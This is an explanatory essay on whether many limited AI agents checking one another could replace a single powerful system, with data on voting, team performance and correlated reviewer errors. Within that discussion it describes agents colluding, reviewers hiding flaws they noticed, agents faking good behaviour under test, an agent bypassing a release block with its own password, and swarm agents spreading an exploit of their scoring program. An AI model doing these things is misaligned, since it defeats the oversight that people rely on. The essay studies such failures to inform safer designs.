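# Many modest AI agents overseeing one another as an alternative to a single powerful system

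## What is being proposed, and what would have to be true for it to work?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Some researchers and writers, and recently OpenAI's chief executive, have argued that many limited agents that divide the work and check each other could replace one very capable system and would be safer. Versions of the idea differ on who owns the agents, how the agents are limited, and which danger the arrangement is meant to prevent.

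A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. An instance is one running copy of a model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand instances of the same model, all with the same weights. Oversight means checking an agent's work or conduct, with some power to correct or stop it. A reviewer is an agent whose job is to check another agent's output. Agents collude when they cooperate in ways their developers or users did not intend. An agent that sees another break a rule and tells nobody can also be colluding.

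The word "agent" has no sharp definition, as Drexler acknowledged in his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*. He was inclined to use it for a system best thought of as directed toward goals, one that plans and interacts with the world. A driverless car fits this description, but a translation program, which only turns one text into another, does not. Some of the designs below include parts that, like the translation program, are not agents in this sense.

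### Three meanings of "modest"

People who favour many modest agents over one powerful system can mean three different things by "modest".

An agent can be modest in ability, meaning that its model is weaker than the best that developers could build. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want a limit of this kind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they hope AI laboratories will agree on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

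An agent can also be modest in the range of its tasks. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system does better work if it knows history, chemistry and human motives, and it might know all of these better than any person, but its only task would still be to translate text.

The third limit is on time and on resources such as money, computing power and access to accounts. Drexler used "service" to mean something a system does for somebody "in bounded time with bounded resources".

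An agent can easily have one of these limits without the others. A weak model that runs for months with a company's administrator password is modest only in ability. A highly capable model with ten minutes to check one file and no internet connection is modest in task and resources, but not in ability. An argument that rests on one kind of modesty may therefore not support a scheme that relies on another.

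### One organisation, many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges a picture that then dominated thinking about AI risk. In that picture, developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single agent with general ability, which rewrites itself to become more capable and pursues its own goals in the world. All of this improvement happens inside the agent, where nobody can inspect it.

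Drexler started from the fact that AI systems come out of research and development. He argued that advances in AI will automate human tasks one after another, including the parts of AI research that people still do themselves. Progress will then speed up without any single system having to rewrite itself. Developers will build separate products from a shared and improving stock of techniques. One of those products can be a service that develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task. Drexler named the result "comprehensive AI services", and in his talk he remarked that the C for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the G in AGI.

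The proposal keeps the development of AI systems separate from their use. A system that translates documents does not need the tools for building AI systems, and its developers can test a stable product at length before they release it. Developers can also constrain a component without understanding its inner workings. They can limit the information it receives, compress a large model into a smaller one that holds less information, restart a system from a saved state so that it keeps no memory of earlier work, or train narrow specialists and combine them. They can also set systems against each other, with rival proposals, independent reviews, and one team attacking a design that another defends.

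Drexler acknowledged risks in this approach. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that the services would make such agents easier to build. People with bad intentions would also find the services useful. Interactions among many service providers might even produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, a problem he left for further study.

In a later essay, Drexler updated the design for large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. He contrasted a "unitary agent" with an "open agency", in which different systems propose, criticise and carry out plans. The table shows his comparison.

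| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal to the agent, and by default they include gaining power | People supply them as prompts, and various models answer with rival plans |
| Plans | Internal, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Written out, with independent critics to help in choosing among them |
| Actions | The agent acts, possibly against opposition | Various task-oriented agents each take small steps |
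| Control | People confront a powerful and perhaps deceptive agent | Independent monitors guide the revision of plans |

He did not want every job organised this way, since a single agent can play a board game or drive a car efficiently and with little trouble. The open agency suits long projects that already require people with many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He argued that merging planning, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have major drawbacks in such projects and would not simplify them.

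The architecture in Drexler's essay describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill the roles. A large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of them, because, as Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence." His agents are modest in task, time and budget, but not necessarily in ability.

Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, reduces the scheme to four jobs. Generative models compete to propose plans. Humans choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in steps, within a schedule and a budget. Other systems oversee the work and report to humans, who can then change the plan. Drexler also argues that designers can make collusion among the parts a losing strategy. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher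 known as davidad used the name "open agency" for his own design, which he later replaced with a research programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government funding agency.

In all these designs, one organisation assigns the roles, pays for the computing power and can, at least in principle, remove a component that misbehaves.

### Agents of many owners under common rules

No one manages all the agents when they belong to different people and firms and deal with each other across the internet. For example, when a shopper's agent bargains with a retailer's agent, neither owner can inspect or switch off the other's agent. Proposals for this setting rely on institutions instead of a manager.

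In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose having many AI agents oversee one another. Instead of expecting progress to lead to "a single colossal oracle", they hold that intelligence has always grown through social organisation and will keep doing so in mixed societies of people and AI agents. They also want an alternative to the usual way of correcting a model today, in which people rate its answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They point out that human societies rely on courts, markets and bureaucracies, whose roles stay the same whoever fills them, rather than on everyone's virtue.

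The proposal's examples come from government. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups. A court's system might examine whether a risk assessment from the executive branch meets constitutional standards. Private systems would check public ones in turn, and people would hold some of the roles throughout.

*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism, based on the premise that a strategically competent agent can fake good behaviour during tests, so safety cannot depend on what goes on inside it. The framework has public documents that state what is forbidden, detectors that look for violations, controllers that impose consequences, and logs that the system can add to but not delete from. An agent may keep whatever goals it has, including deceptive ones, as long as it does not gain by behaving badly. In the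 simplest case, suppose that an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, and that the system catches it with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *L*. The agent loses on average by breaking the rule whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 1,000, the detectors would have to catch more than one violation in ten.

*Governance by Design* (2026) specifies sixteen institutions for an internet-wide society of agents, drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what a stable society requires. One of them maintains shared technical standards and enforces agents' contracts; without it, the paper predicts that agents will free-ride or defect. Every institution is meant both to keep order among the agents and to preserve human oversight of them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes more generally that safety should be treated as a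 property of the institutions agents inhabit, not just of a single model. The agents in that paper have individual objectives and considerable autonomy, unlike the components of an open agency, which receive their goals as prompts.

The agents here are modest mostly because of the rules they operate under. An agent may be very capable and may run for as long as its owner pays, but its role and the penalties attached to that role limit what it can profitably do.

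### Many rival systems, none dominant

The version that has drawn the most public attention concerns how power is distributed across society, much more than how agents divide a task. *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, a July 2026 essay by the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam, contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world, the most trustworthy builders are the first to create one extremely powerful AI, and safety depends on their having designed it perfectly. In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from "the checks and balances of distributed capabilities".

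In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) said he would love to see the whole community "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He thinks several companies with closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download, are much less risky than one laboratory, and he sees open-weight models as a further gain.

Altman made a similar case in October 2026, in a podcast interview that Cheeky Pint (2026) published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He argues that society is robust because many people keep each other in check. Each of these agents would still be smarter than a human, so they are modest only compared with the single system. The industry is actively discussing the single-system alternative.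 That same month, Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Each system in a plural world can be as strong as its makers can build it, because the scheme limits only its lead over the others. Such a world could consist of a few dozen competing unitary agents, so a person can accept this version and reject the rest. Naam (2026) comes close to doing so in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubting that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. Conversely, a company that had defeated all its rivals could still run its own AI as an open agency, with proposers, critics and auditors.

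### A thousand copies of one model

All three versions rely on one agent noticing what another has missed, and the number of agents is a poor guide to how often that will happen. If a gap in a model's training leaves it unable to recognise a certain kind of security flaw, every instance of that model has the same gap, because they all run on the same weights.

If each of three reviewers misses one flaw in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at one in ten, however many reviewers are added. Real instances of a model fall somewhere between these extremes. They can have different instructions and read different documents, and their outputs vary partly by chance, so one copy may well catch another's mistake. They are less likely to catch mistakes caused by a blind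 spot in the weights they share. Researchers call errors correlated when several models make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that diversity among AI systems is essential to independent checks. He noted the argument that agents with the same knowledge and objectives would be equivalent in effect, and therefore not independent. He also listed similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier.

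Agents with different roles may still run on the same model. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever occupies them. They also describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and recombine the results. Under a system that combined these ideas, one model could serve as judge, attorney and jury. Separate ownership does not guarantee different models either, because two rival firms may rent the same model from the same developer.

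### Four conditions, and one software change

Suppose a company lets a group of agents maintain its website. A manager asks for password-reset links that work on phones. One agent writes the change, another tests it, a third reviews the code, and a fourth releases it to the live site. The new code has a flaw. A reset link still works after the customer has used it, so anyone who finds an old link can take over the account.

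The group of agents must be able to do the work. Resetting a password, for example, involves the phone app, the email system and the customer database, and at least one agent has to understand how they fit together. Otherwise, each agent may deliver a part that passes its own test while the whole fails, and the company will go back to a stronger system. Checking the work also takes ability. The larger the capability gap between a reviewer and the agent whose work it checks, the more the reviewer may have to judge code it does not fully understand.

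The reviewers must also not share mistakes. The agent that wrote the code never considered what happens to a link after its first use. If the testing and reviewing agents run on the same weights, they may miss it too. Their two approvals would then provide little more assurance than one.

Suppose instead that the reviewer does notice the old link. It must then report the link to somebody other than the agent that wrote the code. It might not do so, because its training rewarded quick approvals, because the writing agent persuaded it to approve the code, or because the two are colluding. The manager would find it hard to tell these cases from an honest oversight, since an approval looks the same whether the reviewer missed the flaw or kept quiet about it.

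Last, a person or another agent must be able to stop the action in time. If the releasing agent alone controls access to the live site and proceeds as soon as the tests pass, the reviewer's warning will come too late to prevent an accident. The power to stop the action must also cover unofficial ways of carrying it out. Holding back the official release achieves nothing if the writing agent has its own password for the live site.

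Who has the power to stop an agent depends on the version of the proposal. Inside one company, the manager can withdraw the releasing agent's access. Where the agents have different owners, the company can refuse the change but cannot halt somebody else's agent, so that would take something like the controllers in *Institutional AI*. In a plural world, there is no common off switch, and the power belongs to whichever rival, court or government can act in time.

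## Can many modest agents do work that would otherwise need one stronger system?

A weak agent can fail at a job because the job is long or because it is hard. Every step of a long job may be easy, but an agent that errs once in a hundred steps will almost certainly err somewhere in ten thousand. A hard job contains at least one step that the agent usually gets wrong. Small models working together have completed an extremely long job for which people had already worked out the method. There is much less evidence that they can do hard jobs.

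### A million moves without an error

Splitting a task into small steps is called decomposition. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked single models to write out the whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

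Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received a written strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which then went into the next call. These "agents" have no tools or memory, and are more like Drexler's bounded services than like agents that pursue a task over many steps.

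For every move, the system collected at least three answers and counted identical ones as votes for the same candidate. An answer won once it was three votes ahead of every other. The system discarded any answer that broke the required format or was longer than 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), because confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted. Voting settled the great majority of moves quickly, though one took 18 rounds, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

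A more advanced model would have brought little benefit, because small models made errors on single moves about as often as advanced reasoning models did. Small models also cost much less per answer, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is independent and right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead of the other.

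Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer. If it contains j wrong votes, it must contain j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The winning sequence is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever the value of j. Because each winning sequence has exactly one losing mirror image, the same factor relates the total probability of a right result to that of a wrong one. The two totals add up to one, which gives:

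probability that a step succeeds = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The probability that a whole task of s steps succeeds is this number raised to the power s. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step fails | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
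| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one adds about one vote per step and makes a failure about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. In the actual experiment, the model's short answers were wrong roughly once in a thousand. At that accuracy (p = 0.999), a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error.

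The same formula shows when voting stops helping. If p is below one half, the wrong answer is more likely to win, and requiring a larger lead makes that even more likely. With p = 0.4, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but an answer that must lead by four votes is right only 16% of the time. More votes can correct occasional slips but can't make up for an ability that most of the voters lack. The formula also overestimates accuracy when voters share errors. Meyerson and colleagues found that on some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers made such cases less common.

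### Steps known in advance and easy to compare

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy was in every prompt, so no agent had to work out how to solve it. Every position had one correct next move, so a program could count the votes by checking whether two answers were identical. Two good paragraphs of legal advice, or two working versions of a password-reset page, will almost never be identical. Somebody would have to judge whether they are equivalent, and that may be as hard as doing the work.

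Each agent also has to handle only a few steps. At p = 0.99, an agent that must make 1,000 moves in a row gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting on sequences that long would take an enormous number of attempts before the right answer pulled ahead. Meyerson and colleagues showed that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. With one step per agent, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

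Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that an ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, which they distinguished from "insight", the ability to find the plan. In preliminary experiments, they also had agents do the planning. Some agents split a problem in two, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the smallest pieces or voted on how to combine the results. Early results were promising on multiplying large numbers, which is difficult for language models, but every multiplication still has one correct answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes another system that uses decomposition and consensus, and it also aims to get reliability from redundancy instead of from better individual agents.

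Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in extreme decomposition. An agent that sees only one small step can be kept away from everything else, its work is simple to audit, and it has little opportunity to collude. These are good reasons to prefer the method wherever it works, but they apply to the agents that carry out the plan, not to the planner. If only a very capable model can find the right steps for a new drug or a large software project, a powerful system is still needed as the planner, and it sees the whole task.

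### One agent against a team with the same budget

Most work does not come with a list of steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks in which an agent must gather information and respond to what it finds. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Teams and single agents were also allowed the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team could use less than an agent working alone.

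There were four kinds of team. Members of an independent team worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. In a decentralised team, all the members exchanged messages and tried to agree. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let members message each other. The table gives average scores and each team's gain or loss as a percentage of the single agent's score.

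| Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+81%) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9%) | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+2%) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2%) | −15% |
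| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39%) | −70% |

On average across all benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect (−0.3%), because large gains on work like the financial tasks offset large losses on work like the Minecraft tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. They could all work at the same time, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In the Minecraft tasks, a player must make an object from materials in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the only necessary work. The messages between them used budget that a single agent would have used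 on the task.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models this limit by treating a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. The number of agents with useful work at any moment cannot exceed the number of steps that are ready. In the Towers of Hanoi system, each call needed the position produced by the previous one, so extra agents could vote on the current move but could not start on later ones.

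Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark. Their explanation is that the team still has to coordinate but has less to gain. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they tested on software and command-line tasks. It has exceptions, such as the decentralised teams that improved slightly on a single-agent score of 62.9% in office work. Its statistical support is also weaker than it first appears, because the regression term linking a single agent's score to the effect of extra agents loses significance once the analysis accounts for the fact that all 260 combinations come from just six benchmarks.

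Coordination meant that teams took between 58% and 515% more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, depending on how they were arranged. Per token, a single agent had about three times as many successes as a centralised team and five times as many as a hybrid one. The fitted curve suggests that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven, although ten is well beyond the team sizes used to fit the curve.

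Comparing systems on equal budgets is a fair test of efficiency, but it is a severe test of a safety proposal, because a company that wants several agents to check each other might willingly pay three times as much for the same result. Some of the losses in the table might shrink with larger budgets. The losses on Minecraft planning would probably be the hardest to remove, since much of the extra work there was unnecessary.

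### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents and found that their gains over single agents were often minimal. They developed a classification of failures by closely reading 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did. Human annotators who applied it independently agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The full dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces. Pan (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, reports that the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of standard benchmark tasks.

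The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In one published breakdown, reproduced in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as when one ignored what another had told it or worked from a different assumption. The remaining fifth or so came from poor checking of the result or ending the task too early.

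These shares do not measure how many failures using a team adds. An agent working alone can also suffer from vague instructions or declare a job finished too soon, and Cemri and colleagues did not design the shares to separate such failures from the rest. Only misalignment between agents clearly requires more than one agent. However, some of the problems persisted when Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration.

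Later work suggests that the classification is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined problems that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers judged that 39 of a random sample of 50 did not fit any of the 14 kinds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Most of the problems came from how the agents reached agreement or from their failure to recover from a mistake, and many began when the agents first saw each other's answers. A team can therefore lose a correct answer that one of its members already had.

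### Whether large groups add ability

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Much larger groups, often called swarms, have since become common, and researchers disagree about whether the larger size makes a group more capable or mainly faster.

Evans and colleagues make the most ambitious case for groups. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could manage. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They also cite experiments on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, these models write what amounts to a conversation between speakers with different points of view who question and correct each other.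 When researchers strengthened this conversation, the models' accuracy improved.

The experiments support the idea that disagreement helps reasoning. They are weaker evidence that many agents are needed, because each conversation took place inside one model. If a single system can argue productively with itself, it can get some of the benefit of a group on its own.

The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He argued that groups can also become stupider and that science now yields less for each unit of effort, which suggests that collective intelligence does not simply grow with size. He suggested that humanity's collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now be roughly in balance, and that agents trained on human knowledge might then reach the same limit. He did not claim to know this,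 but wanted researchers to find out before going further and to stop relying on analogies with human society, including his own. He also warned about the vested interests of people who promise breakthroughs. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all belong to a research team at Google, but Holme's post is friendly towards them and does not accuse them of anything.

Experiments on swarms offer some support to both sides. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran swarms of 32 coding agents on a difficult optimisation problem and varied only how many of the others each agent could see. When every agent could see all the attempts and scores, the agents copied the best program so far, even though its lead was small, and progress stalled. When each agent could see only three or six others, the swarm kept different approaches alive for longer. After the fully visible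 swarms had stalled, these swarms gained 5 to 16 times more on a test the agents had not seen.

Copying spread bad solutions too. In the fully visible swarms, once one agent found a way to exploit the local scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and more than 90% of the late gains disappeared on the unseen test. This herding is a clear example of the collective stupidity Holme had in mind. The remedy came from research on human groups, which Evans and colleagues had urged AI developers to use. Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

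Naam argues that more agents mainly add speed. In his October 2026 essay on swarms, he compared the assumptions in forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" with experiments on agents working in parallel. The measured gains on harder problems levelled off far sooner than the forecasts assume. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He extrapolated his curves for a billion agents from much smaller experiments, and he acknowledges having less data than he would like.

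The philosopher Toby Ord quantified the tradeoff between using more agents and giving one agent more tokens, as Clark (2026) reported in the newsletter *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held for another tenfold increase, using a hundred times as many agents would match giving one agent 9 to 25 times as many tokens. Ord still considers this a substantial gain, large enough that swarms might make an intelligence explosion more likely.

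Token use per agent can also start to rise while the group is still quite small. In the software projects that *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined, agents used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. This finding doesn't cover the quality of the software.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, mentioned an example on the other side. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations that describe how fluids move, and many people credited a large swarm of agents. The result shows that a swarm of very strong models can contribute to work at the limits of mathematics. But without a comparison with one such model given the same total computing, we can't tell how much of the credit belongs to the swarm.

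### Strong teams and modest teams

The large groups of agents that attract attention today mostly consist of frontier models, the most capable available, so their successes are poor evidence that a group of weak models could replace a strong one.

Frontier models do not always work well together either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with swarms of the company's Claude models. The agents cooperated efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They had more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is encouraging for Drexler's design, which uses bounded services and assigned roles, but less so for a society of agents with many owners.

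Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, directly tested the setting with many owners by simulating groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and others overrode requests from people they did not represent. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. For group orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering before they had read their messages.

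Kim and colleagues again provide the most useful evidence on weaker models, and it is mixed. More capable models did better in every arrangement, so the strength of the individual agents still mattered. Teams of the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash improved as they grew to seven agents, then declined. On the financial tasks, however, teamwork made up for a considerable difference in ability. Google's models scored 28% alone, compared with 46.5% for OpenAI's, but reached 74% in centralised teams. The precise size of the gain is doubtful, because Kim and colleagues report 63.1% for centralised teams overall, while the scores they give for the three companies' teams average more than that. Even 63.1% is well above what OpenAI's models scored alone.

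Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one team on the web research tasks. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers scored 42%, against 32% for a team of only strong models. OpenAI's and Google's models did worse when mixed this way. Across 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points below comparable teams of strong models, and the decentralised ones scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger members. For all three companies' models, strong workers helped more than a strong orchestrator. A company that followed this finding would have a modest agent supervising agents more capable than itself.

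Neither Kim and colleagues nor Meyerson and colleagues could test their teams against the frontier models of late 2026, which are much stronger than the models of 2025. A company choosing between a team of small models and one current frontier model would need to see both attempt the same open-ended project, with the cost of planning and checking counted for both. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for modest teams is strongest for work that divides into independent parts or into small steps whose answers a program can compare.

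## Do several checkers catch more errors than one?

The classic argument for asking several judges instead of one is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

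Suppose each voter is independently right 70% of the time. All three of three voters are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven voters, the figure is 92%. Majority voting fixes the number of votes in advance, unlike the lead-by-k rule in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but both rules fail when voters are usually wrong.

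In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) doubt the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because they see a tension between its two assumptions, that voters err independently and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters who have read the same misleading document will tend to make the same mistake, so their errors are not independent. We can restore independence by looking only at cases where they have all read that document, but in those cases each voter is probably wrong.

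### What correlation does to a vote

The correlation r between two voters' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong together. It determines how much the share of correct votes varies from one question to the next. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. When every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Correlated votes are therefore as steady as a smaller number of independent ones:

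effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, a hundred votes are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that this effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many voters join.

| Correlation | 5 votes are worth | 100 votes are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
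| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

This number describes how steady a vote is, and does not by itself give the chance that the majority is right. *Odds Law* separates two cases. In the first, some questions are harder than others, but each voter is more likely right than wrong on every one. A majority vote with enough voters will then get them all right, and correlation only increases the number of voters needed. In the second, something the voters share makes each of them more likely wrong than right on some questions. If each voter is only 30% likely to be right on one question in ten, for example, a very large group will get almost all of those questions wrong by majority vote, so its overall accuracy can't be much above 90%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes different assumptions about how errors are correlated, but similarly finds that adding language models to a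 group does not bring the error rate down to zero unless the correlation is zero.

### Faults that every reviewer misses

A company can let any single reviewer block a change instead of having reviewers vote, so a fault gets through only if all of them miss it. Five reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their misses were independent.

Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. All five then miss the 10% of faults in that blind spot. Together they catch nearly all the others, so their combined miss rate is about 10%, more than 300 times what it would be if their misses were independent. Adding a second reviewer lowers the miss rate from 20% to about 11%, and adding the other three lowers it by only about one more percentage point.

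*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for groups of three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often all of them will fail together. For example, suppose a set of faults is divided into four equal groups, A, B, C and D. In one team of three, every reviewer misses A, and each also misses a different one of the other groups. In another team, the first reviewer misses A and B, the second misses B and C, and the third misses A and C. In both teams, each reviewer misses half the faults and any two both miss a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. But the first team as a whole misses a quarter of the faults, while the second misses none.

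Letting any reviewer stop a change also blocks more sound changes. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, and these errors are independent, together they will block about 23% of them. A company that finds this too slow may require a majority to stop a change, but then a reviewer who is alone in seeing a fault will be outvoted.

All these figures assume that reviewers report whatever they notice.

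### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write programs for the same job. The programs all run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Advocates expected people working separately to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that passed 200 test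 cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

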